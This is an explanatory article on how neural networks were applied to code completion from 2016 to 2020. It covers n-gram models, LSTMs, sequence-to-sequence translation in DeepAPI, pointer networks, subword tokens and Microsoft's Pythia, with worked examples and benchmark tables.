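# Deep-learning code completion, test generation and backlog classification, 2016 to 2020

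## How a neural network learns to predict and translate code

Code completion is an editor feature that suggests what the programmer will type next, from one name to a whole line. Mainstream editors of the 2000s used the rules of the programming language to list the names that were legal at the cursor. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers and companies trained neural networks on large collections of public code and used them to choose and order the suggestions. They also used similar networks to write unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code gives the expected result. Other networks of this kind labelled the entries in a team's backlog (its list of pending work, such as bug reports and feature requests) or estimated the effort each would take. Many of the methods came from research on human language, where predicting the next word and translating a sentence were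 already standard problems.

### Lists of valid names

When a Java programmer types a variable's name and a full stop, Eclipse, a widely used Java editor, opens a menu of every method that the variable's type allows. For a text field in SWT, a library for graphical interfaces, Bruch, Monperrus and Mezini (2009) counted more than 160 entries, in alphabetical order, in *Learning from Examples to Improve Code Completion Systems*. Eclipse's own source code typically calls no more than five of these methods on a text field, and it never calls some, such as `wait()`. Svyatkovskiy, Zhao and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Pythia* that scrolling through a list like this often takes longer than typing the method's name in full.

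The obvious fix is to rank methods by how often they occur in existing code. Bruch and colleagues tested this on about 27,000 queries. For each query, they took a variable from real code, deleted half of the method calls on it and used the system to suggest the missing ones. They measured recall (the share of the missing calls that the system suggested) and precision (the share of its suggestions that were right). Eclipse's full list had a recall of 100% and a precision of about 1%. Ranking and filtering by frequency raised precision to 34% but lowered recall to 49%. A count over all code cannot distinguish between setting up a text field and reading what the user has typed, which require different methods.

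Their best system used context by searching the example code for variables of the same type, in the same kind of method and with the same calls already made. It then counted which other methods programmers had called on those variables. If two of three matching snippets called `setText()`, the system suggested `setText()` with a confidence of two thirds. It achieved a recall of 72% and a precision of 82%. Context improved the results greatly, but the researchers had to decide by hand what counted as context, and they tested only method calls on a single library.

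### Code as predictable text

Hindle, Barr and colleagues took a more general approach in *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012), treating a program like any other text. They argued that although programming languages permit endless variety, the programs people write are mostly simple and repetitive, so a statistical model can predict them. They called this property naturalness, by analogy with natural language.

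They tested the idea with an n-gram model, which predicts the next token by counting what followed the same few preceding tokens in its training data. A token is the unit that a model reads or predicts, such as a name, keyword or bracket. With n = 3 the model looks at two preceding tokens:

$$p(a_i \mid a_{i-2}\,a_{i-1}) = \frac{\text{count}(a_{i-2}\,a_{i-1}\,a_i)}{\text{count}(a_{i-2}\,a_{i-1}\,*)}$$

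The asterisk stands for any token. For example, the line `for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)` tells a program to repeat something n times and contains the pair `i <`. If that pair appears ten times in the training code, followed by `n` six times, `len` three times and `10` once, the model gives `n` a probability of 0.6 after `i <`. It would give zero to any token that never followed the pair in training, even a sensible one, so practical models add smoothing, which moves a little probability to unseen combinations.

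To grade such a model, researchers run it over code that it has not processed before and record the probability that it gave to each token that really came next. Cross-entropy averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and for a text of N tokens it is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(a_i \mid a_1 \dots a_{i-1})$$

Perplexity is 2 to the power H, where H is the average loss per token in bits. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive tokens, the losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so H is 2 bits and the perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower values of H and perplexity indicate better predictions.

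On English text, Hindle and colleagues found a cross-entropy of about 10 bits when the model ignored context and just under 8 bits when it used long contexts. On ten Java projects, it fell to between 3 and 4 bits, a perplexity of 8 to 16. To check whether Java's lower figure came only from a stricter grammar, the researchers trained a model on one project and tested it on the nine others. The cross-entropy was always higher than on unseen parts of the same project. Since all ten projects share Java's grammar, some of the regularity must come from each project's own names and habits. The comparison does not show how much of the gap between Java and English is due to grammar.

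Hindle and colleagues then merged the model's predictions with Eclipse's menu and tested the combination in simulation on 200 files from five projects. It made 33% to 67% more correct suggestions than Eclipse alone for tokens of up to six characters. The gain was only 3% to 16% for tokens of seven to fifteen characters, because the most frequent tokens tend to be short. About half of the correct suggestions were project-specific names.

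Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns, but a programmer sees only a short list of suggestions. Two other measures are used to evaluate that list. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the right answer is among the first k suggestions. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of one divided by the rank at which the right answer appears. If a tool ranks the right name first in one completion, second in another and fourth in a third, its top-1 accuracy is 33%, its top-3 accuracy is 67% and its top-5 accuracy is 100%. Its MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58. A programmer may therefore still have to read down the list even when a tool has perfect top-5 accuracy.

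### Vectors and memory

After `i < n;` in the example line, the next token should be `i`. A three-token model predicts it from only the previous two tokens, `n ;`, so the name of the loop variable lies outside its window. Widening the window quickly makes the data too sparse, since a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows a trillion different triples and most of them never occur in any training set. The missing context can also matter for correctness. In *Deep Learning for Source Code Modeling and Generation*, Le, Chen and Babar (2020) give the example of a program that opens a file and must close it even if an error occurs in between, where many lines may separate the two calls.

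A second weakness of counting is that it treats pieces of code as unrelated even when they differ only in their variable names. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two loops that run backwards, one written with `i` and `N`, the other with `j` and `M`. A programmer would recognise them as the same loop, but in a table of counts they are different strings, so evidence about one doesn't help predict the other.

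Embeddings address this weakness. An embedding is a list of numbers, commonly 100 to 1,000 of them, that represents one token in the network's fixed vocabulary. Training adjusts the numbers so that tokens programmers use in similar ways end up with similar lists. In the embeddings that Svyatkovskiy and colleagues trained on Python code, `np` is close to `numpy`, the library it usually stands for. In the example line, `i` would be close to `j`, so what the network has learned from loops over `j` also applies to this one.

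For the distant context, most systems before the transformer used a recurrent network. It reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a vector, the hidden state, after each. In a plain recurrent network the training signal fades over long distances. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a separate memory vector and a set of gates that control it:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + u_t \odot g_t \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

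Here c is the memory, h the hidden state and g the new content, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gates f, u and o hold values between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current token and the previous hidden state. Gate f sets how much old memory to keep, u how much new content to add, and o how much of the memory to pass on to the prediction. When the network reads the opening bracket of the example line, it can switch one memory cell on and keep it on, with f near 1 and u near 0, until it reads the closing bracket. Other cells can store the loop variable while the network reads `n ;`, which makes `i` the likely next token.

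In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) examined individual cells in LSTMs that they had trained on the Linux kernel's source code, one character at a time. They found one cell that was active inside quotation marks, another that was active inside the brackets of an `if` condition, and a third whose value rose with indentation depth. The quotation cell kept its value over about 230 characters, although training had sent corrections back over only 100.

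On the kernel code, the LSTM did modestly better on average than an n-gram model with a context of 20 characters, with a cross-entropy of 0.84 per character against 0.889. Its advantage came mostly from characters that depend on something much earlier in the text. The LSTM was also far smaller, at 11 megabytes against 3 gigabytes, which matters for a tool that has to run on a programmer's own machine.

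### From prediction to translation

The methods described so far continue a text from where it stops. Translation starts from a complete input and produces a separate output, which may differ from the input in length and language. For example, the input might be an English request and the output a line of code.

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, built a translator out of two LSTMs. The first, the encoder, reads the input and compresses it into a vector v. The second, the decoder, starts from v and emits one token at a time until it produces an end marker:

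$$p(y_1 \dots y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid v, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Given "count from zero up to n", the encoder would produce v and the decoder would emit `for`, `(`, `int` and so on. The decoder still predicts the next token, but its predictions depend on the request as well as the code it has written so far. Any file of code supplies training examples for prediction, because each token is the correct prediction from the text before it, but translation needs pairs of inputs and matching outputs, which somebody has to find or make.

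A single vector is a narrow channel for a long input. Sutskever and colleagues found that merely feeding in the source sentence backwards, so that its first words stood close to the first words of the output, cut perplexity from 5.8 to 4.7. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) removed the bottleneck itself by means of attention. With attention, the decoder has access to every hidden state of the encoder, and for each output token j it computes a fresh weighted sum:

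$$c_j = \sum_{t} \alpha_{jt}\, h_t$$

A small network, trained jointly with the rest of the model, computes the weights α. When the decoder emits `0` in the example line, most of the weight can fall on "zero". When it emits the loop bound, most can fall on "n". Attention also works within a single sequence. For example, a completion model that has reached the second semicolon can put most of its weight on the earlier `int i`.

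A decoder outputs probabilities for the next token, and a search procedure uses them to build a finished line. Taking the most likely token at every step can produce a poor line overall, because a good first choice may have only bad continuations. Beam search instead keeps several partial outputs. With a width of two, it might hold `for (int i` and `for (int j`, extend both with every possible next token, keep the two most probable results and repeat until it reaches end markers. Sutskever and colleagues got most of the benefit of beam search with a width of two. The method also produces several finished candidates ranked by probability, which an editor can show in a menu.

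An LSTM has to process tokens in order because each step needs the result of the one before. The transformer, introduced in 2017, removes this dependency. It consists of layers of attention, and in each layer the vector for every token becomes a weighted mixture of the vectors for the tokens around it. A layer processes all positions at the same time, which makes good use of graphics processors. Attention alone ignores token order, so the network adds information about position to each embedding. When the task is to predict the next token, the network also blocks attention to later tokens. In the example line, the position after the second semicolon draws on `int i` in one step, and would still do so if a hundred tokens lay between them.

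### DeepAPI: from an English request to a list of calls

*Deep API Learning* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) applied this kind of translation to a common programming problem. A programmer often knows what a program should do but not which library functions will do it. These functions form the library's application programming interface (API). The paper's system, DeepAPI, took a request such as "read text file" and returned a sequence of calls to Java's standard library, beginning with `FileReader.new` and `BufferedReader.new`.

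The training pairs came from comments that programmers had already written. Gu and colleagues downloaded 442,928 Java projects from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and picked out the methods with a documentation comment. They paired the first sentence of each comment, as the English text, with the method's library calls in order. To list the calls, they parsed the method into an abstract syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure. For example, they paired "copies bytes from a large InputStream to an OutputStream" with `InputStream.read`, `OutputStream.write`. This gave 7,519,907 pairs, and they held back 10,000 for testing.

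DeepAPI's encoder consisted of two recurrent networks, one reading the request forwards and the other backwards, and its decoder was a third recurrent network with attention. All three used gated recurrent units, a simpler alternative to the LSTM, with 1,000 hidden units each. The researchers also weighted the calls so that very common ones such as `Logger.log`, which reveal little about the task, counted for less than rare ones. Training took about 240 hours on one graphics processor. Beam search then produced a ranked list of sequences for each request.

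To score the output, Gu and colleagues borrowed BLEU from machine translation. BLEU compares a candidate sequence with a reference, here the calls that the human programmer had written, and measures how many runs of one, two, three and four items they share:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big)$$

Each p is the share of the candidate's runs of length n that also occur in the reference, with one added to the numerator and denominator. BP is a penalty for candidates that are too short. If the reference is a-b-c-d-e and the candidate is a-c-d-b, all four single items match, so the first share is 5/5. Of the three pairs, only c-d matches, which gives 2/4. No runs of three or four match, which gives 1/3 and 1/2. The length penalty is 0.78, and the score is about 42 out of 100. Adding one inflates the scores of sequences this short, since the candidate gets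 1/2 for runs of four without matching any. Scores for API calls are therefore hard to compare with scores for French sentences.

DeepAPI's first answer scored 54.42 on average. On the same data, SWIM, an earlier tool that matched the words of a request to likely APIs and then searched for code that used them, scored 19.90. A keyword search followed by a program that looks for common patterns scored 11.97. The encoder-decoder scored 48.83 even without attention or weighting, so most of DeepAPI's lead over SWIM came from the basic design. Part of the reason is that SWIM ignores word order and cannot reliably distinguish "convert int to string" from "convert string to int", whereas DeepAPI returned suitable calls for both.

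BLEU does not check whether code compiles or whether it is equivalent to the reference, two tests that Allamanis and colleagues list as bearing more directly on code. Two different sets of calls may read a file equally well, but BLEU rewards only the one the original programmer chose. A sequence that closes the file before reading it is useless but may lose only part of its score. DeepAPI's output could not be compiled because it had no arguments or variables, and it listed the calls from both branches of an `if` statement one after the other.

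Gu and colleagues had two developers judge the answers to 30 requests. The developers rated 80% of DeepAPI's top five answers relevant, compared with 44% of SWIM's. The comparison somewhat favoured DeepAPI, because the researchers had written 13 of the requests to show its advantages. DeepAPI's first relevant answer to "get current time" ranked tenth, and its answer to "parse xml" left out the calls that create the parser, perhaps because programmers often place them in a different method.

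In *Deep API Learning Revisited*, Martin and Guo (2022) reran the original program on the original data and obtained a score of 54.71, which confirmed the published result. They also found that much of the data was duplicated, probably because programmers reuse code within and between projects. When they removed the test pairs that also occurred in the training set, 2,441 of the 10,000 remained, and the score fell to 20.97. Most of the published score therefore reflected requests that were already in the training data. It is unknown how far DeepAPI outperformed SWIM on new requests, because SWIM's 19.90 came from the original test set, duplicates included. The developers' ratings are more reliable, since none of the 30 requests appeared in the training data.

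Martin and Guo also compared the recurrent network with CodeBERT, a transformer that other researchers had pretrained on code and English. They added a new Python dataset and used both the original DeepAPI program and a later version.

| BLEU score of the first answer | Java, original test set | Java, duplicates removed | Python, duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAPI, original program | 54.71 | 20.97 | – |
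| DeepAPI, later version | 38.26 | 12.41 | 14.14 |
| CodeBERT | – | 24.17 | 41.56 |
| CodeBERT without pretraining | – | – | 35.52 |

On Python the transformer was far ahead even without pretraining. On Java it beat the original DeepAPI program by only about three points, so the size of its advantage depends heavily on the data and on which version of the older system it is compared with. CodeBERT also took up four times as much disk space and split words into tokens differently, so attention may not account for the whole gain. Both networks still failed on simple requests. For "create socket", which in Python needs the single call `socket.socket`, the recurrent network returned `time.time` twice and CodeBERT returned `time.sleep`.

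## Predicting names that were not in the training vocabulary

The neural networks described so far choose each token from a fixed vocabulary, a list compiled from the training code. This suits DeepAPI because a standard library has a limited number of functions. But a completion tool must also suggest names that programmers invent for their own variables, methods and classes, and every project brings new ones. A name missing from the vocabulary is called an out-of-vocabulary token.

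The following Python snippet reads a file line by line into a list and prints the list's length:

```python
staff_roster = []
for name in open("staff.txt"):
    staff_roster.append(name)
print(len(staff_roster))
```

`name` and `len` would be in any vocabulary, but `staff_roster`, which the programmer types three times, probably would not. A tool can hardly guess that name in the first line. By the last line, the name already appears earlier in the code, but a model with a fixed vocabulary still cannot suggest it.

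### The out-of-vocabulary problem

Karampatsis, Babii and colleagues (2020), in *Big Code != Big Vocabulary*, found that 13,362 Java projects contained 11.6 million distinct words, a quarter of which occurred only once. Even this vocabulary lacked 42% of the distinct words in their test projects. It is also far too large for a network, which stores a vector and computes a probability at each step for every word. With 512 numbers per vector, the input vectors alone would contain about six billion numbers. Researchers usually kept only the most frequent words and replaced all others with a single "unknown" marker. A vocabulary of 75,000 words lacked 79% of the distinct test words.

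Counting distinct names overstates how often unknown names occur in code, because common names recur. Karampatsis and Sutton (2019), in *Maybe Deep Neural Networks are the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code*, report that a list of about 74,000 tokens used by earlier researchers covered only 20% of the distinct identifiers (programmer-chosen names) in the test code, but about 85% of identifier occurrences. A model limited to that list could never correctly predict the remaining occurrences, roughly one in seven.

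The marker also removes information from the context. If `staff_roster` and `error_log` both become "unknown", the model can no longer use the names to tell that one is about employees and the other about errors. Rare names in the vocabulary are represented almost as poorly, because training adjusts their vectors only a few times.

### Copying names from earlier code

A copy mechanism, also called a pointer network, outputs a token by selecting it from the input. It uses attention weights over earlier positions as probabilities for copying what stands there. Since many tokens are not copies, the model mixes this copy distribution l with the ordinary distribution w over the vocabulary:

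$$p(x) = s\,w(x) + (1-s)\,l(x)$$

The network computes a new value of the switch s, between 0 and 1, for each prediction. Suppose s is 0.3 when the model reaches `print(len(` in the example. The vocabulary distribution assigns 0.5 to `name` and 0 to `staff_roster`. The attention weights are 0.6 for `staff_roster` in the third line, 0.2 for the same name in the first line and 0.2 for `name`. The mixture assigns `staff_roster` a probability of 0.7 × (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.56, and `name` a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29.

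Bhoopchand, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Python Code Suggestion with a Sparse Pointer Network*, built a mixture of this kind on top of an LSTM. Their copy component attends only to the last 20 identifiers and skips the keywords and brackets in between, so it reaches further back than attention over the last 20 tokens. To avoid part of the vocabulary problem, they replaced every name that a file defines with a placeholder before training. Each placeholder, such as `var142` or `attribute826`, combines the kind of name with a random number. The placeholders can be in the vocabulary, but the words inside the original names are lost, and an editor would have to put the real names back.

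The researchers trained and tested on their own collection of 949 popular Python projects, with 41 million lines in all.

| Accuracy on Python | Top-1, all tokens | Top-1, identifiers | Top-5, identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 57.9% | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| LSTM with attention over 20 tokens | 61.3% | 21.4% | 29.9% |
| LSTM with attention over 50 tokens | 63.2% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
| Sparse pointer network | 63.0% | 27.3% | 43.6% |

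The plain LSTM's predictions were correct more than half the time overall but almost never for identifiers, where programmers most want help. Bhoopchand and colleagues stress that the pointer network predicted identifiers 13 times more accurately than the plain LSTM. However, ordinary attention over 50 tokens was slightly more accurate still on the first suggestion, so most of the gain came from giving the LSTM any access to earlier tokens. The pointer network's advantage was that it could use tokens from further back. In one example, it was the only model to make a good suggestion for a class attribute declared 67 tokens earlier.

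Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Code Completion with Neural Attention and Pointer Networks*, aimed directly at missing names. Their pointer mixture network places the two weighted distributions end to end instead of adding them:

$$y = [\,s\,w \;;\; (1-s)\,l\,]$$

The model picks the largest entry in the combined list. In the example, the largest entry is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, for the position of `staff_roster` in the third line, compared with 0.15 for `name` from the vocabulary. The model then outputs the token at that position, which does not have to be in the vocabulary.

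Li and colleagues tested it on two public benchmarks, one of JavaScript and one of Python, that became standard for completion research. Each has 100,000 GitHub files for training and 50,000 for testing, stored as abstract syntax trees. They flattened each tree into a sequence of nodes. A node has a type, such as "a variable that the program reads here", and a value, such as `staff_roster`. The task is to predict a node from all the nodes before it. There are at most a few hundred types, but 2.6 million distinct values in the JavaScript set and 3.4 million in the Python set.

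| Benchmark and vocabulary size | Values outside the vocabulary | Of all values: outside it but copyable | LSTM | With attention | With attention and copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript, 1,000 | 20% | 8% | 69.9% | 71.7% | 73.2% |
| JavaScript, 50,000 | 7% | 2% | 78.6% | 80.6% | 81.0% |
| Python, 1,000 | 24% | 9.3% | 63.6% | 64.9% | 66.4% |
| Python, 50,000 | 11% | 3.2% | 67.3% | 69.8% | 70.1% |

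Copying added 1.5 percentage points with the tiny vocabulary and less than half a point with the realistic one. The network could point only to the previous 50 nodes, while an average Python file in the benchmark has about 600. Most of the missing values did not occur within those 50 nodes, which limited the possible gain. Even so, the net gain was at most a fifth of what perfect copying would have brought. The pointer had learned something, because a version that pointed at random positions scored slightly below the model without copying. A non-neural decision-tree model that Raychev and colleagues published in 2016 remained ahead on JavaScript, at 82.9%, but scored 69.2% on Python, just behind the pointer network.

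Copying cannot predict `staff_roster` in the first line of the snippet, because the name has not appeared before. Karampatsis and Sutton also objected that the network learns no vector for a name outside its vocabulary, so it cannot learn what tends to follow that name.

### Building names from subword tokens

A rare name such as `staff_roster` can be made of common words, so one approach is to split names at underscores and capital letters, following programmers' naming conventions. In the Java corpus of Karampatsis and colleagues, this cut the vocabulary from 11.6 million to 1.27 million, which is still too many. When they kept the 75,000 most frequent pieces, 20% of the test vocabulary was missing. Splitting everything into single characters would leave nothing out, but it makes the sequences so long that it is hard for the network to relate a name to its context.

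Subword tokens are a compromise between words and characters. They are frequent fragments of names, and a method called byte-pair encoding, which began as a data compression algorithm, finds them by counting. It starts from single characters, joins the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new symbol, and repeats this a set number of times. Suppose that the training code contains `staff` five times, `poster` four times and `user_id` three times:

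| Step | Pair joined (count) | `staff` | `poster` | `user_id` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | s t a f f | p o s t e r | u s e r _ i d |
| 1 | s + t (9) | st a f f | p o st e r | u s e r _ i d |
| 2 | e + r (7) | st a f f | p o st er | u s er _ i d |
| 3 to 5 | the pairs left in `staff` (5 each) | staff | p o st er | u s er _ i d |

The method encodes a new name by applying the same merges in the same order. For example, `staff_roster`, which never occurred in training, becomes `staff`, `_`, `r`, `o`, `st`, `er`. The single characters stay in the vocabulary, so in the worst case the method can spell out any name that uses them.

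Karampatsis and colleagues ran up to 20,000 merges on 1,000 Java projects set aside for this step. With 10,000 merges, no test name was out of vocabulary, and more than 97% of the fragments occurred over 1,000 times in the corpus, often enough to learn good vectors for them. Only some splits follow the meaning of the name. With 1,000 merges, `DefaultMutableTreeNode` was split into `Default`, `M`, `ut`, `able`, `Tre`, `e`, `Node`, and with 5,000 into `Default`, `Mutable`, `TreeNode`. A name containing the misspelling "inculded" was split into `in`, `cul`, `ded` and the intact word `template`.

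The model now predicts one fragment at a time, and an end marker shows where a name is complete. The probability of a name is the product of the probabilities of its fragments and the end marker. If the model gave a probability of 0.8 to each of the six fragments of `staff_roster` and to the end marker, the name's probability would be 0.8⁷, or about 0.21. Beam search then looks for the most probable complete names to show in the menu.

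### Cached n-gram models against neural networks

Subword tokens entered code completion during a debate about whether neural networks were worth using for code. In 2017 Vincent Hellendoorn and Premkumar Devanbu compared recurrent networks with an n-gram model that they had improved by adding nested caches. These are extra tables of counts from the code that the programmer is working on, starting with the current file and extending outwards to the rest of the project. After the third line of the snippet, such a cache already contains `staff_roster` and what followed it. The cached model outperformed an off-the-shelf neural network. This was a surprise, since networks consistently beat n-gram models on natural language, and Hellendoorn and Devanbu suggested that deep learning might not be the best choice for code.

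Karampatsis and Sutton replied in 2019 that the fixed vocabulary was at fault. To make training feasible, Hellendoorn and Devanbu had used 1% of their Java corpus and dropped all words that occurred five times or fewer. Karampatsis and Sutton instead trained a recurrent network on subword tokens. As a counterpart to the cache, their network takes a single training step on each stretch of code in a new project after predicting it, which shifts its weights towards the project's names and coding patterns.

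The fuller comparison by Karampatsis and colleagues a year later used the same small Java training set and test projects as Hellendoorn and Devanbu, plus a far larger training set. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks, as percentages, with every model learning from the test project as it goes:

| Model | Small set, all tokens | Small set, identifiers | Large set, all tokens | Large set, identifiers |
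|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram model with nested caches | 74.6 | 56.8 | 75.0 | 59.1 |
| Network, fixed vocabulary | 71.0 | 37.2 | – | – |
| Network, subword tokens | 77.0 | 52.7 | 79.9 | 59.0 |
| Larger network, subword tokens | 77.3 | 55.4 | 82.4 | 62.9 |
| Larger network, subword tokens and cache | 78.3 | 58.3 | 83.3 | 65.5 |

In the first two rows, as in the 2017 finding, the cached n-gram model beat the network with a fixed vocabulary, by almost 20 points on identifiers. Subword tokens closed most of that gap. On the small training set, however, the n-gram model was still the best at identifiers until the researchers gave the larger network a cache, which stored recent names and the five tokens before each. Moving to the large training set improved the n-gram model by half a point overall and the larger network by about five.

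Subword tokens help more when the network can learn from the project at hand. When Karampatsis and colleagues switched that learning off, the subword network beat the fixed-vocabulary one by only 1.5 points on the small set (63.8 against 62.3). With learning on, the gap was six points, probably because a network can learn a project's invented names only if it can represent them. Hellendoorn and Devanbu were therefore right that local code matters a great deal, but n-gram models are not the only ones that benefit from it.

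The results for other languages are more mixed. On the large Python set, the bigger subword network scored 87.6 and the cached n-gram model 71.2. On the large C set, the n-gram model scored slightly higher than the network, 84.3 to 83.2. Karampatsis and colleagues noticed a lot of duplicated code in the C corpus, which may have helped the n-gram model because it looks up what it has stored. The large n-gram models needed 50 to 60 gigabytes of working memory, more than most programmers' machines have, while the networks needed 250 to 400 megabytes when making suggestions.

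### Ranking a list of valid names

A subword model can also assemble names that don't exist. In the snippet it might offer `staff_poster`, which would make the program fail. Aye and Kaiser (2020), in *Sequence Model Design for Code Completion in the Modern IDE*, objected to this and to the time that the search takes. In their idealised case, the tool needs the 56 most probable names, each made of three fragments, and the search has to run the network 28 times. Programmers perceive a menu as instantaneous if it appears within 100 milliseconds, which leaves under 3.6 milliseconds per run. Karampatsis and colleagues considered their search fast enough for an editor, but reported only that ten suggestions took "a fraction of a second".

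Editors can already get valid names from static analysis, which examines a program without running it. At `print(len(`, it can list every name the program may use there, including `staff_roster`, `name` and Python's built-in functions. The network then only has to rank these names.

Aye and Kaiser built a code completion system for Dart, a language developed at Google, that can predict names outside its vocabulary. Its main network takes in names split at capitals and underscores, so it can use the words inside an unfamiliar name. It outputs whole tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and runs only once for each menu of suggestions. A second, smaller network estimates the probability that the next token repeats one of the previous 100. The system assigns that share of the total probability to those tokens, so a name like `staff_roster` can receive a score even if it isn't in the vocabulary.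 In public Dart code, almost 60% of all keywords, identifiers and literal values repeated one of the previous 100 tokens.

On a large company's internal Dart code, the network's first suggestion was right 71.4% of the time, and its first five included the right one 88.6% of the time. Static analysis suggestions, in their original order, scored 5.5% and 12.5%. On public code the network scored 69.5% and 86.0%, and a version that read whole tokens scored about three points lower on each. Storing the parameters at lower precision shrank the network to 65 megabytes. In Aye and Kaiser's speed test, this also cut the average response time from 179 to 109 milliseconds, still slightly over the limit.

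Svyatkovskiy, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Memory-Efficient Neural Code Completion*, went further and dropped the output vocabulary altogether. They concentrated on what follows a full stop, as in the third line of the snippet. Static analysis recognises that `staff_roster` is a list and returns `append`, `clear`, `copy` and eight other methods in alphabetical order. One network turns the previous 80 tokens into a vector c, another turns each candidate name k into a vector e, and the system compares them:

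$$p(k) = \frac{\exp\big((Wc)\cdot e_k\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big((Wc)\cdot e_j\big)}$$

W is a matrix learned in training, and the sum runs over the candidates only. If the only candidates were `append`, `sort` and `pop`, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The system computes a candidate's vector from the fragments of its name, so it can also rank a method that never occurred in training.

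The researchers tried 64 combinations of components on 7.4 million completions from 2,700 popular Python projects, after removing duplicate files. The table gives results for networks of about 50 megabytes, except in the first row, which uses only a count of how often programmers use each method.

| System | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Time per suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate list, most frequent method first | 41.8% | 72.0% | 0.02 ms |
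| Fixed output vocabulary, recurrent network | 55.9% | 76.6% | 7.2 ms |
| Candidate list, recurrent network, whole names | 68.8% | 87.9% | 5.6 ms |
| Candidate list, recurrent network, byte-pair fragments | 70.1% | 89.8% | 7.7 ms |
| Candidate list, transformer, names split by convention | 65.4% | 87.4% | 25.9 ms |

Replacing the fixed vocabulary with a candidate list raised top-1 accuracy by 13 points, while byte-pair fragments added just over one point. The list also saves memory, because the network no longer stores every name it might suggest. A 3-megabyte version with byte-pair fragments still reached 66.4% and 88.0%.

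Fragments helped more with libraries that Svyatkovskiy and colleagues had kept out of the training data. On `jax`, a numerical computing library, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.09 with a fixed vocabulary, 0.25 with candidates in random order and 0.54 with byte-pair fragments. On `pyspark`, a library for processing large datasets, fragments reached 0.56, but random order already scored 0.49, so the network improved the ranking much less.

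The method depends on the quality of the static analysis. It cannot generate a name for a new variable, and it has nothing to rank if the analyser cannot determine a variable's type. These tests also used finished code. When Microsoft deployed a 50-megabyte version in its editors, top-5 accuracy fell from about 90% to about 70%. Later studies of logged completions examined this kind of gap in detail.

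### Syntax trees, transformers and current models

The transformer did worse than the recurrent network in that comparison, but it was small and had only 80 tokens of context. In *Code Prediction by Feeding Trees to Transformers*, Kim, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used a transformer of about 160 megabytes with 1,000 tokens of context, and it beat the recurrent network on the 150,000-file Python benchmark. They also tested whether a transformer predicts better from a syntax tree than from plain text. Their best design lists the nodes of the tree from the top down and from left to right, so `len(staff_roster)` becomes a sequence such as "call, read a variable, `len`, read a variable, `staff_roster`". When the model predicts `staff_roster`, the preceding node already shows that an existing variable must come next.

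| Mean reciprocal rank, Python benchmark | All tokens | Variable and module names | Function parameter names |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, plain text | 36.6% | 38.2% | 57.7% |
| Transformer, plain text | 50.1% | 54.1% | 66.2% |
| Transformer, syntax tree | 54.9% | 62.7% | 64.8% |

These figures are lower than those of Li and colleagues on the same files mainly because Kim and colleagues scored only the names and values at the tree's leaves. Li and colleagues also counted the inner nodes, most of which have an empty value that is easy to predict. Replacing the LSTM with the transformer added 13.5 points, and using the tree added another 4.8. Part of the gain from the tree may come from information that an editor would not yet have. In `x = y + z`, the node for the addition comes before `y`, so the model is given the addition before it predicts `y`, but a programmer who has typed only `x =` has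 not yet entered it. A tool for live use would also have to build trees from unfinished code, which is often syntactically invalid.

Kim and colleagues used a fixed vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and left unseen names to future work, for which they suggested copying or subword tokens. A tree-based model in *Structural Language Models of Code* (2019) combined the two ideas by copying either a whole name or a fragment of one from the context, and copying greatly improved its results. ATLAS, a system that writes the assert statements of unit tests, also relied on copying.

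Subword tokens became the standard solution. GPT-C, the transformer behind Microsoft's IntelliCode Compose, used them in 2020, and *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code* (2023) describes code generation as predicting whole words or parts of words and joining them. Today's large language models still use subword tokens. They have no separate pointer network, much as *Code Completion using Neural Attention and Byte Pair Encoding* (2020) had predicted for models with byte-pair vocabularies. A transformer repeats `staff_roster` in the last line of the snippet by attending to the earlier occurrences and generating the name one subword at a time.

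## Pythia: a recurrent network inside Microsoft's editor

Pythia, an LSTM that Microsoft trained on Python programs, became part of a product, whereas most of the networks described so far ran only in experiments on stored code. It ranked the methods in the completion menu of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. It ran on the programmer's computer, so its designers had to weigh accuracy against memory and speed. They also had to beat a simpler model that Microsoft had already released.

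### The Markov chain in the first IntelliCode

Microsoft launched IntelliCode in May 2018 as an experimental extension for Visual Studio, one of its code editors. When a programmer typed a full stop after an object's name, the extension put a few likely methods, marked with stars, above the usual alphabetical list. At first it supported only Microsoft's C# language. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Visual Studio IntelliCode* (2018), its training data came from over 2,000 GitHub projects, each bookmarked by more than 100 users. Python support in Visual Studio Code followed in July. Microsoft's *Visual Studio IntelliCode expands AI-assisted coding to Python in Visual Studio Code* (2018) gives an example using TensorFlow, a machine-learning library with hundreds of functions. The starred suggestions after `tf.` change with the surrounding code.

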